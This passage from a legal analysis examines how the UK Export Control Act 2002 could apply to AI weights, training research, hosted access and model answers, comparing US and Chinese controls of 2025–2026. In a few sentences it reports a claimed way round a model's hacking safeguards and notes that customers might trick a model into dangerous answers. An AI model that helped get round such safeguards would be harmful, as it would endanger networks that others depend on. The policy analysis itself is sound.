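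Section 8 limits what ministers may put in an order, but it doesn't exempt individual researchers. Someone who breaches a valid order can't escape liability by showing that they were emailing about science. The control list has its own exclusion for research, which is narrower than section 8 because it covers only "basic" research. FIPR pointed out in 2003 that British funding bodies expected applicants to emphasise practical uses, so a scientist's grant application could be evidence that the work was not basic.

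### A university paper

Suppose a team in Edinburgh finds a way to halve the cost of training a large model, and writes a paper about it with a colleague in Toronto. Section 8 protects each stage of this work. Exchanging drafts and test results is communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, posting the paper makes information public, and forwarding it afterwards is communicating public information.

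Ministers could still try to justify an order by arguing that the method would help a hostile state build systems to attack British networks. But cheaper training also helps hospitals and allies, and other teams may be close to the same discovery. If the authors have already presented the work at a seminar, banning the paper might achieve little.

The case for control would be stronger if only a few details made the paper dangerous, such as settings that reliably removed a model's refusals to help with biological weapons. Ministers could then control those details and let the team publish the rest. They could also delay publication until developers had fixed the problem, since a permanent ban would go too far if a three-month delay was enough.

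### A company's secret research

An engineer at Larkfield AI Limited, the fictional London laboratory, emails the parent company in Virginia a confidential note about the same kind of method. Larkfield will never publish the note. Whether section 8 protects the email depends on whether secret company research falls within "the ordinary course of scientific research".

Larkfield has a good argument from the wording. Section 8 does not mention universities, and Parliament chose "scientific research" after rejecting a clause about "academic teaching or research". Griffiths told the Commons that the new clause "applies to all those engaged in scientific research" (Hansard, 2002), and presented this as an improvement on the Lords' clause. Courts can consider a minister's clear statement if an Act is ambiguous, and this one is directly relevant.

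Research communications can also be protected when they are secret. Section 8 deals with publication separately, so the words about scientific research must protect some communication that is not public. Sharp welcomed the clause because it recognised that "a great deal of research does not see the light of day", including ideas that turn out to be wrong. Larkfield's engineers form hypotheses, run experiments and tell their colleagues what happened. Companies do much of the most advanced AI research, and emails like this one are an ordinary part of it.

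The government could reply that Parliament was thinking about academic freedom. When Sainsbury explained why the clause covered unpublished work, his example was an academic who keeps research private until it is ready to publish. Larkfield, by contrast, wants to keep its method private for as long as it is valuable. Officials could describe the email as delivering a trade secret to its owner, which is closer to a commercial transfer than to scientific discussion.

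Ministers could also argue that Larkfield's broad reading of "scientific research" protects too much. An arms manufacturer's engineers run experiments and email each other about the results, and Parliament passed the Act partly to control emails about weapons designs. But the broad reading would not leave ministers powerless, because section 8 still allows necessary controls, and they can easily show that controls on missile designs are necessary.

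Larkfield probably has the better argument for a note that reports experiments or explains a method. Its argument is weaker for instructions on installing a finished model, and weaker still for a file of weights, which is more a product of research than a communication about it. A court might decide based on the message's purpose. An email asking colleagues to check a surprising result would then count as a research communication, but one sending them the final settings for next month's product would not.

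Ministers might be able to control the email even if it is protected. They would have to show that the control is necessary, and a real threat to national security could be enough. They could give less weight to a company's freedom to share secrets within its own group than to a university's freedom to publish, but they would still have to consider the company's freedom and keep the order narrow. An order that stopped Larkfield's London staff from discussing any research with head office would be hard to justify if the danger came from one method.

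### Releasing weights to the public

A laboratory that posts its weights for anyone to download is making information generally available to the public, so section 8 protects the release. The protection applies whether the laboratory is doing science or advertising its products, but only if weights are "information", the word the Act also uses to define technology. A laboratory that tried to escape the Act by arguing that weights are not information would therefore lose its section 8 argument too.

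Other ways of providing a model are less clearly protected. Weights given only to twenty approved universities are not generally available, although sharing them might count as scientific communication. Hosted access lets the public use a model without making its weights public. A laboratory that sells downloads to anyone could reasonably claim that its weights are generally available, as newspapers are even though people pay for them.

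Ministers could make a strong case for stopping the release of a very dangerous model's weights, because nobody can reverse a release. Restricting exports to particular countries would not solve the problem, because a public website serves all of them. A ban on posting the weights might therefore be the least restrictive measure that would work. Ministers could still allow the laboratory to publish a paper about the model, offer hosted access, or let independent experts test it.

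Ministers would have a weaker case for banning the release of a model if people could already download a similar one from a foreign website. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and banning the release of a British model that was no better would add little to anyone's security. Ministers would need to show what the British release would add, such as a new ability or a much cheaper way to run the model.

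Once the weights are public, sharing them is also protected. Lord Moser asked in 2002 how ministers could justify banning people from communicating information already in the public domain. Sainsbury admitted that this was difficult to imagine, but suggested that a particular country or company might be unable to get hold of something generally known. That could perhaps apply to an obscure document held in a few libraries, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a popular model with copies on servers all over the world.

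The answer is less clear for leaked weights. Section 8 does not require the original publication to be lawful, so stolen weights could become "generally available". But if the only copy was on a slow, little-known server, ministers could argue that the public did not yet have general access, and that a copy on a fast British server would make the leak much worse. A restriction would only be useful if they acted within days.

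### A confidential finding and a foreign partner

Suppose Larkfield shares an unpublished finding with a Canadian company under a confidentiality agreement. Neither company plans to publish it, so section 8 protects the transfer only if it is part of the ordinary course of scientific research.

A joint experiment would probably qualify for protection under section 8. FIPR gave the example of Serpent, an encryption algorithm that researchers in Britain, Israel and Norway developed together. The researchers exchanged more than 600 emails containing fragments of code, test data, hypotheses and sketches of proofs, but published only a specification and a handful of papers. If section 8 protected only published work, it would not cover most communication between scientists.

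If Larkfield instead sold the finding to the Canadian company for use in a product, with no joint research, it would look like an ordinary technology deal. The confidentiality agreement would not settle the matter, because research partners sign such agreements too. A court would need to look at what the two sides were doing together.

The agreement could affect whether a ban was necessary. If the Canadian company could store the finding securely and promise not to pass it on, ministers might be able to protect national security by granting a licence that required those precautions. They would have more reason to refuse a licence if the company had suffered repeated thefts, or if Canadian law allowed it to send the finding to a country that worried ministers.

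### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent American case involved results that a government wanted to keep secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses independently while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, were not affected.

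VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked AI laboratories to pause this work as well as keep quiet about it, and that it was unclear whether they all paused. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. According to the same report, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

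Anthropic had been more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. A British order against publishing these results would have been hard to defend, because other cryptographers needed to know about the flaws and criminals could do little with them.

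Ministers would have had a much better case for an order in December if Larkfield's London researchers had made the discovery. Publishing the methods could have helped thieves and foreign intelligence services attack systems that still used the weaker cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving to the new standards until the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. An order that covered only the methods, and lasted only until the most important systems had moved, could well have been necessary.

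Larkfield could have replied that it was already keeping the methods secret, so ministers did not need to compel it. That would be a good argument if ministers trusted every person and company that held the findings, but a voluntary promise does not bind an employee who leaves. The joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is more persuasive against pausing research than against withholding a method, since an adversary might still need months to find the method.

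Ministers would have had to treat the warning about the weakness differently from the method of attacking it. Banks and software developers needed to know that they should replace their cryptography, and the two companies told them so without explaining how to attack it. A ban on any mention of the weakness would have left defenders unprepared, so it would probably have gone further than necessary.

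An order could also have accidentally blocked the warning. If Larkfield had sent the details to the US government, or to an American company that maintains the affected software, that would have been a transfer abroad, so ministers would have needed to exempt such reports or license them immediately. They would also have had to describe the methods in a published order without revealing the secret.

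The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible US rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and make it harder for customers to use commercial AI to find weaknesses. British ministers could not use section 2 to impose a general clearance rule, because such a rule would control who may do the research even if the results never left the laboratory.

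## Why can the Act not stop research at home, and how close can it come?

The Act cannot stop research at home because it controls the movement of goods and information, and a laboratory can train a model without sending anything to anyone. A London company could build a more capable model even under the strictest possible control order. But ministers could make its work much harder by cutting it off from computers abroad, restricting what its researchers tell each other if somebody may use the information overseas, and requiring it to report on what it holds.

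### What the four powers leave out

Section 2 of the *Export Control Act 2002* lets ministers prohibit or regulate the "transfer" of technology. The section uses the words "development", "production" and "use" only to describe what the information could be used for. A laboratory that held controlled weights could therefore keep using them to automate AI research.

When Larkfield AI Limited, the invented London laboratory, trains a model on its own computers in Slough, nobody passes information to anyone else. Data moves constantly between chips, and section 2 covers some transfers from one "place" in the UK to another, but a court would be unlikely to treat two chips in the same rack as two places, because ministers could then require a licence for almost any computation. The Act says only that a place includes a vehicle, vessel or aircraft, which also suggests something larger than a chip.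 Copying weights from Slough to a data centre in Manchester looks much more like a transfer, but ministers could control it only if there was reason to believe that someone may use the weights abroad.

Section 3 covers technical assistance only if someone provides it outside the UK. Ministers could use it to stop Larkfield from sending an engineer to Virginia to set up an automated research system, but not to stop an American specialist from flying to London to set up the same system there.

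Section 4, on trade, comes close to reaching domestic research. It lets ministers control the acquisition of goods, which includes hiring or borrowing them, and does not require the goods to be abroad. Read literally, it could let ministers require a licence from anyone who buys or rents AI chips in Britain. But trade controls must be tied to an export or transfer control. Advanced chips already need an export licence, so ministers could perhaps license British sales to catch smugglers. They would struggle to justify refusing chips to a laboratory that planned to keep them in Britain. In its notes to the *Export Control Act 2002*, the government envisaged using section 4 to control overseas trade in military, paramilitary and embargoed equipment. Section 4 also would not cover chips the laboratory already owned, because using them does not count as acquiring them.

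The Act doesn't cover imports, but it repealed only the export provisions of the 1939 Act, so the older power over imports survived. Ministers might be able to use that power to keep new chips out of the country, which would slow a laboratory's growth but leave its existing computers running.

Section 7 allows an order under the earlier sections to provide "for an activity to be prohibited unless authorised by a licence". It only supplements those orders, so it doesn't give ministers a separate power to require licences for whichever activities they choose, even though "activity", read alone, could include research.

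### Conversations inside a laboratory

The Act comes closest to regulating research itself through route (c), which covers transfers between people or places in the UK. Suppose a Larkfield engineer discovers a cheaper training method and explains it to a colleague at the next desk. Speech counts as a transfer, so an order could require a licence for the conversation if there was reason to believe someone might use the method abroad.

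Larkfield easily meets that condition because its parent is American, and a parent company normally uses what its subsidiary discovers. The presence of a foreign colleague is weaker evidence, since a French engineer who has settled in London may never take the method abroad, and a British engineer who has accepted a job in California may well use it there.

Larkfield could argue that a strict order makes its own condition harder to meet. If the order bans sending the method to Virginia and Larkfield obeys, people in Virginia are less likely to use it. Ministers could answer that people break rules, change jobs and remember what they have learned. The test is only whether someone "may" use the technology abroad. Larkfield could still weaken the government's case by separating the London team from the parent and keeping its files where only London staff could open them.

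Critics of the Bill objected to controls based on possible future harm. In Telepolis' *Knowledge Transfer Controls and Academic Freedom*, Ross Anderson suggested opponents could argue that it is excessive for a government to curtail academic liberties because something bad might happen, though it may decide to do so after something bad has happened.

The present control on domestic transfers requires a much stronger link to harm. Article 10 of *The Export Control Order 2008* applies only if the sender knows that the technology is for weapons of mass destruction, or the government has told the sender that it may be. The sender must also know, or have heard from the government, that someone may use it outside the UK. Article 10 can apply to teaching in a British university. It exempts information in the public domain but, unlike the Order's controls on listed items, not basic scientific research.

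Britain therefore has a precedent for requiring a licence for a conversation between two people in the country, but only when it concerns a weapons programme. An order covering every discussion of AI training methods would interfere with far more research on much weaker evidence of harm, so it would very probably fail the necessity test in section 8. An order covering one dangerous method, within one company that shares its results with a foreign parent, would be more likely to pass.

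### Foreign colleagues and the American rule

American law relies much more on nationality. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an American company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa in San Francisco, it normally makes an export to India. The UK has no such rule, and the government's guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, says that the recipient's nationality does not affect whether export controls apply. Nationality does matter under the separate Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires some foreign nationals to obtain a certificate before they study certain subjects in the UK.

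In June 2026 the American government temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. British ministers could not easily impose the same rule under the Act, because an employee's nationality proves little about whether the technology may be used abroad. Ministers would also have to show that a transfer took place, which is doubtful if the employee only asks the model questions without receiving its weights.

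### Training on computers abroad

A laboratory that trains on foreign computers is much more exposed to a transfer ban. To start a training run in Virginia, Larkfield's London staff send over the code and data, and they may later send corrections and new settings. During the run, the program regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights. Engineers can restart from a checkpoint after a fault, or change it to try a different approach. Sending any of this from London to Virginia is a route (a) transfer. Ministers could ban it, which would stop the London staff from doing the research even though the research itself would remain lawful.

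An order would have to depart from current licensing practice to have this effect on every laboratory. *Exporting military or dual-use technology* ties a transfer to who can open a file rather than where the server is, so a British start-up could rent chips in Iceland, keep everybody there out of its files, and train a model without ECJU regarding any of this as a transfer. To stop this, ministers would have to define the destination as the computer's location, which the word "place" in route (a) allows. Section 8 might not help the start-up much, since sending a file to a rented machine does not communicate anything to another researcher.

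A ban might not stop a run that had already begun, because the code and data would be in Virginia and the program would keep running. Ministers could ban further instructions from London, even a message to lower one setting, but the parent company's American staff could take over and finish the run.

The start-up has no staff in Iceland, so its run would continue only until something needed fixing. A ban would therefore be more effective against the independent British company than against the American company's subsidiary, even if the subsidiary's model was more dangerous.

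The start-up could try to move the run to Britain by downloading the latest checkpoint to London. Ministers would probably not object, since they would want the weights in the country. The start-up's main problem would be finding enough chips in Britain to continue.

### Training on computers in Britain

Suppose Larkfield does all its training in Slough instead. Suppose also that an order bans every transfer of weights, code, data and training methods out of the UK, and ECJU grants no licences.

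| What the London staff want to do | If the computers are in Virginia | If the computers are in Slough |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new training run | Unlawful, because the code and data must leave the UK | Lawful |
| Correct a fault during a run | Unlawful if they send a correction or instruction | Lawful |
| Set up copies of the model as automated researchers | Unlawful if they send code or instructions | Lawful |
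| Train a new model using the copies' findings | Unlawful if they send code or instructions | Lawful |
| Report the findings to the American parent | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The parent could also keep helping the London team. Route (d) would not normally apply when American staff sent ideas to London on the parent's authority, because no United Kingdom person would make or control the transfer. British law would allow Larkfield to receive the whole group's research while sending nothing back.

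Ministers could add a route (c) control on sharing results within Larkfield, but automation would make it less effective. Human researchers have to tell each other what they find, and the control would cover that. But copies of an AI model are not legal persons, so a result passed between two copies in the same data centre does not go from one person to another. A strict control on conversations between staff might also give Larkfield a reason to automate more of its researchers' work. This is a serious weakness if ministers' original concern was automated AI research.

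A broad ban could also free computers for research. Suppose Larkfield normally uses half of its chips in Slough to answer questions from customers abroad. If ministers stopped the model's answers from leaving the country, Larkfield could use those chips to develop the next model instead. Such a ban would go further than present practice, which might allow the service to continue, as an example in *Exporting military or dual-use technology* suggests. In the example, a company's staff use controlled design software over an internal network. Using the software needs no licence, but opening or downloading the resulting data abroad may need one if the data contains controlled technology.

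### What ministers could find out

Ministers may be able to learn a lot about research that they cannot stop. Section 7(1)(c) lets an order require people to keep and produce records, and section 7(1)(d) lets it require them to give information to anyone the order specifies, such as the AI Security Institute. Ministers could also decide who else may see the information and what those people may do with it. The government originally gave a more modest reason for these powers in its notes to the *Export Control Act 2002*, which say that they help the UK report to international bodies such as the United Nations arms register.

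Current duties mostly concern transfers that companies make under a licence. Under *The Export Control Order 2008*, a company that uses an open general licence must normally register within 30 days of first using it. The company must record what it sent, when and to whom, and generally keep the records for at least three years. Inspectors may enter its premises at any reasonable hour to see the records. The government would learn little from these duties about a laboratory that kept its research in the UK.

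Ministers have asked for much more technical detail in the past. Until February 2017, *The Export Control Order 2008* required some exporters of encryption products to send the government a technical description within 30 days of their first export or transfer under a particular general licence. According to *Schedule 5 Information Security Items*, the description had to cover the encryption algorithms, how the product managed its keys, and how the developer had implemented them, "eg, source code". The rule exempted some tools for developing cryptography if they were for use within the same company group or by a research partner.

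A similar rule for AI could require a laboratory to describe how it trained a model, how much computing power it used and how the model performed in tests. Ministers would need to ask for this information before the transfer, because a report that arrives 30 days after the weights have left, as under the encryption rule, would be too late to stop the transfer.

Ministers would have more difficulty with a laboratory that did not plan to send anything abroad. Section 7 refers to "persons", not exporters, and section 2 allows provisions "in connection with" transfer controls. Ministers could reasonably require anyone who held controlled weights to report where the copies were and who could open them, because otherwise ministers might not know whether a copy had left the country. Monthly reports on how much of Larkfield's research was being done by AI would be harder to justify, because they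 would contain little information about transfers.

The way ministers define the controlled technology could change this. If an order covered the weights of models that can automate AI research, officials would need test results to know which models it applied to. If it used a threshold of computing power instead, officials could justify asking about computing power but would have less reason to ask what a model could do.

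It is less clear whether they could make a laboratory run new tests. "Provide information" most naturally refers to information someone already has. The encryption rule went a little further by also requiring information the exporter could reasonably be expected to obtain. An order might use similar words to require a quick test, but those words would be a weak basis for demanding months of experiments.

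### Conditions on a licence

Ministers could also influence research by attaching conditions to licences. Article 26 of *The Export Control Order 2008* allows a condition to require "any act or omission before or after" the licensed activity. If Larkfield needed a licence to send weights to Virginia, ECJU could require it to test the model first, encrypt the file, or let government experts examine the model.

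The words "any act or omission" could even cover a promise to stop automating research in London. Larkfield would argue that such a condition had nothing to do with the safety of the transfer. It could also turn down the licence and continue its research in Slough. A laboratory that depended on foreign computers would find it much harder to refuse, so ministers would have more bargaining power over it.

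### Using a transfer ban to stop research

A minister may use a statutory power only for the purposes for which Parliament gave it. The Act contains no general statement of purpose, but its long title refers to controls on exports, transfers, assistance overseas and trade, and does not mention research. The guidance for academics says the government aims to prevent misuse, not to restrict research. Guidance can't change what the Act means, but Larkfield could quote it as evidence of how the government has understood these controls.

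Suppose ministers ban Larkfield from sending code to Virginia because they fear that a training run there will produce a system nobody can control. This would probably be a proper use of the Act. The Schedule covers harm from the "transfer or use" of technology, and here the transfer makes the dangerous use possible. Ministers made the thiopental order for a similar reason, because of what American prisons would do with the drug.

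Now suppose Larkfield is doing the worrying experiment in Slough. Ministers ban all its transfers to its parent, and officials tell it that licences will follow once the experiment stops. The experiment doesn't depend on those transfers, so the ban would only put pressure on the company. A court would probably consider this improper, because ministers would be using their power over transfers to control research, which Parliament gave them no power to do.

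Ministers could make a twelve-month order, to which section 5 doesn't apply, and argue that it may control transfers for any purpose. If automated research threatened the country, a court might be reluctant to interfere. But the order could still control only transfers, not research itself. A court would probably accept almost any serious reason for keeping technology in Britain, but it would be much less likely to accept a ban whose only aim was to stop work already being done there.

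Ministers would probably have several reasons for the order. They might fear that spies would steal the weights from Virginia, and also hope that a ban would slow the London team down. The order would probably survive a legal challenge if the fear of theft was genuine and justified the ban on its own. Larkfield's lawyers would look for evidence that this fear was only a pretext, such as a minister's promise to Parliament that the order would pause AI research in Britain, or an official's email about which transfers to block so that the company would have to stop its experiment.

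## What happened when the United States and China put AI models under export control?

The American government has twice put AI models under export control, and neither control lasted. It withdrew a general rule on model weights two days before companies had to comply, and it lifted an order against two Anthropic models after 18 days. China published draft controls in October 2026 that left out models customers use over the internet. The American order had no such exception, and lawyers disputed whether a company exports a model by letting someone abroad ask it questions. British ministers would face a similar problem, because customers of a closed model never receive its weights.

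### The American rule on weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the American control list, for the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models. Under the rule, a company would need a licence to send those weights to any country.

The bureau focused on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's basic design, and competitors can work out much of the supporting code, but training new weights takes a large cluster of advanced chips. The bureau included allied countries because it thought any copy abroad increased the risk of theft, even if a trustworthy company held it.

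Entry 4E091 applied to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on average. It would reach the threshold in about two months:

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 10¹⁵) = 5,000,000 seconds, or about 58 days

Later rounds of training counted towards the total, according to the National Law Review, so a developer could not avoid the rule by training in stages. Officials would normally approve transfers to a list of favoured countries and refuse transfers to other countries.

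Published weights were exempt because American export regulations do not apply to published software and technology. A closed model was also exempt if its training took fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. If somebody had published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt. This was sensible in principle, since there is little point in controlling a model that is weaker than one anybody can download. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, so the publication of an inefficient model could have exempted a closed model that was more efficient and more dangerous.

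The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, but did not remove the text until 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the rule that day, noted that the government had never enforced it. Officials did not rely on entry 4E091 when the government next wanted to control a model, in June 2026, although the entry was still in the regulations.

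### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 a White House executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. The company had previously held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic says the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards. A person close to the company said the US government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

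On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere or giving any foreign person access to them. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, unless they were lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

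Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so it responded to the export control by switching both models off within hours for everyone, including Americans.

The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the letter, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's account of the dispute, gives both versions. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic that Sunday.

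Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemptions applied only to Mythos 5. Some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could therefore use Mythos again, while the public still had no access to Fable. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

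Chinese competitors made use of the shutdown. Knowledge Atlas, the Chinese laboratory also known as z.ai, had just released a new open-weight model, and it told customers that it offered an alternative to models that "can suddenly become unavailable". No government can remotely switch off a copy of a model that a customer already runs on its own computers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the letter, though the new model may explain part of the rise.

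### Lutnick's reasons and powers

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to such a service. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

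The power over military intelligence concerns particular countries, so it was a poor fit for an order that covered every foreign person worldwide. The order would have stopped a Canadian dentist from using Fable to write letters to patients. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for their fear, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

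The interim power has a broader purpose, but officials still had to show that the models were technology. American law defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using something, and the letter did not identify what the models were necessary for. The UK Act has a looser test, under which information only has to be "capable of use" in connection with almost anything.

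Lutnick could act quickly because a letter of this kind needs no public consultation or formal approval from other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had assessed the risk. The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application.

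Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this because it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made it easier to suspect a political motive. The security concern may still have been real, but a review by several departments might have produced better evidence for it.

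### Is hosted access an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. Weights are the clearest case of technology, but a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some the company might have needed to fix the safeguards. It would not have affected ordinary customers.

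Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on use of the running model. Under the American "deemed export" rule, access by a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code. The essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release.

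The bureau's past advice supports that view. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies relied on these opinions, and Mayer Brown found that they were still on the bureau's website after the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, but it suggests that many of them thought the bureau lacked this power.

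The government's best reply is that giving access to a model could amount to slowly releasing it, if enough of its answers can reproduce much of its ability. This would happen through distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this.

The essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. The comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. It also understates the risk of distillation, which is easier to do at scale than reconstructing source code. But distillation requires an enormous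 number of answers, so it would be a better reason to limit bulk use than to ban every foreign customer.

Officials could instead have treated a model's individual answers as technology. A customer clearly receives an answer, so this would not stretch the meaning of "release". Rozenshtein thinks this argument could cover an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool. It would not obviously cover harmless answers, such as help with a wedding speech. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers.

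Anthropic also had a possible defence in the exemption for widely disseminated software, since it had released Fable to the public. But this defence would have been awkward to combine with the argument about access, because if customers never received the model, Anthropic had disseminated only a service.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of the company's reason to sue and left the meaning of "release" unsettled.

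### A model's answers under the UK Act

The UK Act can be applied to a model's answers more easily than American law can. If a customer in Paris asks a model in Slough to repair a program, the reply is information that someone can use, and sending it to France is a transfer under route (a). Ministers would not have to show that the customer had received any part of the model. But an order that covered only weights would not restrict the customer's access, because the weights would still be in Slough, so ministers would have to include the answers as well.

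They would then need to decide which answers to control. If a twelve-month order covered every answer from Larkfield's largest model to anyone abroad, it would include a method for breaking into a hospital's computers, but also a recipe for poached eggs. A lasting order would be difficult to justify for the recipe, which has no obvious link to any harm in the Schedule.

Section 8 is a problem for both kinds of order, since much of a model's output is already public information, such as an explanation of photosynthesis for a student in Lisbon. Ministers could argue that a total ban was necessary because the company could not reliably block dangerous answers. That argument would depend on how well the safeguards worked, which Anthropic and the American government disagreed about.

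Ministers could reduce the problem by controlling only answers about, for example, unknown flaws in software. Larkfield would have to recognise those answers before sending them, and a customer might trick the model into producing one anyway. A fair order would probably make sending such an answer an offence only if the company knew about the risk or failed to take specified precautions.

Distillation would be easier to control, because an order could cover large collections of answers that someone could use to train another model. Larkfield could still answer ordinary questions from abroad, but would need a licence to send ten million answers to a competitor. The competitor could get around this requirement by spreading its questions across thousands of accounts, if Larkfield didn't notice that the accounts were connected.

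A customer's question to an AI model can also be a transfer of technology. Suppose a researcher in London pastes an unpublished training method into a model that runs in Virginia and asks it to check the mathematics. If ministers had controlled that method, the researcher might need a licence to send the question, even though the answer comes back to the UK. As with training on rented computers, this would depend on whether the order defined the destination as the computer's location.

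### Hosted access as technical assistance

Section 3 might let ministers control the service itself, whatever the model's answers contain, because a model that writes software for a customer plainly helps to develop that software. The company still provides the service even if no human engineer is involved, just as a bank provides a service through a cash machine.

This matters most for automated research. Suppose a laboratory in Seoul pays Larkfield to run thousands of copies of its model to do research. The laboratory would gain much of the benefit of the weights without receiving them, and an order covering only the weights would not prevent this. Ministers could control the transfer of the research findings, but they would not have to classify each finding if they controlled the service instead.

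However, section 3 applies only to help provided outside the UK. If the model runs in Slough, Larkfield could say that it does all the work in Britain and only sends the results abroad. Ministers would reply that it provides the service in Seoul, where the customer receives it. Larkfield's argument is reasonable because the Act's notes give the example of help provided through an employee overseas, and because section 2 separately covers sending information out of the country.

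The location of the servers and the company that runs them therefore make a large difference.

| Who runs the model, and where | Customer's location | Control on answers (section 2) | Control on the service (section 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield AI Limited, in Slough | Seoul | Route (a) | Doubtful |
| Larkfield AI Limited, in Virginia | Seoul | Route (b) | Likely to apply |
| Larkfield Inc., in Virginia | Seoul | None | None, unless it acts under a United Kingdom person's control |
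| Larkfield AI Limited, in Slough | London | Route (c), with reason to expect use abroad | None |

Ministers cannot use section 3 alone, so they would first need a transfer control on something like the model's weights or training methods. Larkfield might dispute the connection if the only purpose was to stop foreign customers getting help with ordinary software. It could also avoid both sections by letting its parent run the service from Virginia.

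### China's draft controls

China began to consider controls on its own models soon after the American order. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a briefing from the American think tank FDD, describes a conflict between China's policy of spreading open models and its growing concern about the models' hacking abilities.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering immediately.

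The draft would ban some exports completely. These include AI that generates malicious code, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". Other technologies, such as AI that helps to find software flaws, would need a licence. The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three thresholds for the core technology of large models, any one of which is enough:

- training that takes at least 10²⁶ operations
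- at least two trillion parameters, which are roughly the model's weights
- performance among the ten best models in the world

China chose the same figure for computing power as the withdrawn American rule. The ranking test is less predictable, because a model could enter or leave the controlled group when a foreign competitor released something new. Separate thresholds apply to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. One covers systems that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once and also meet standards for speed and consistency.

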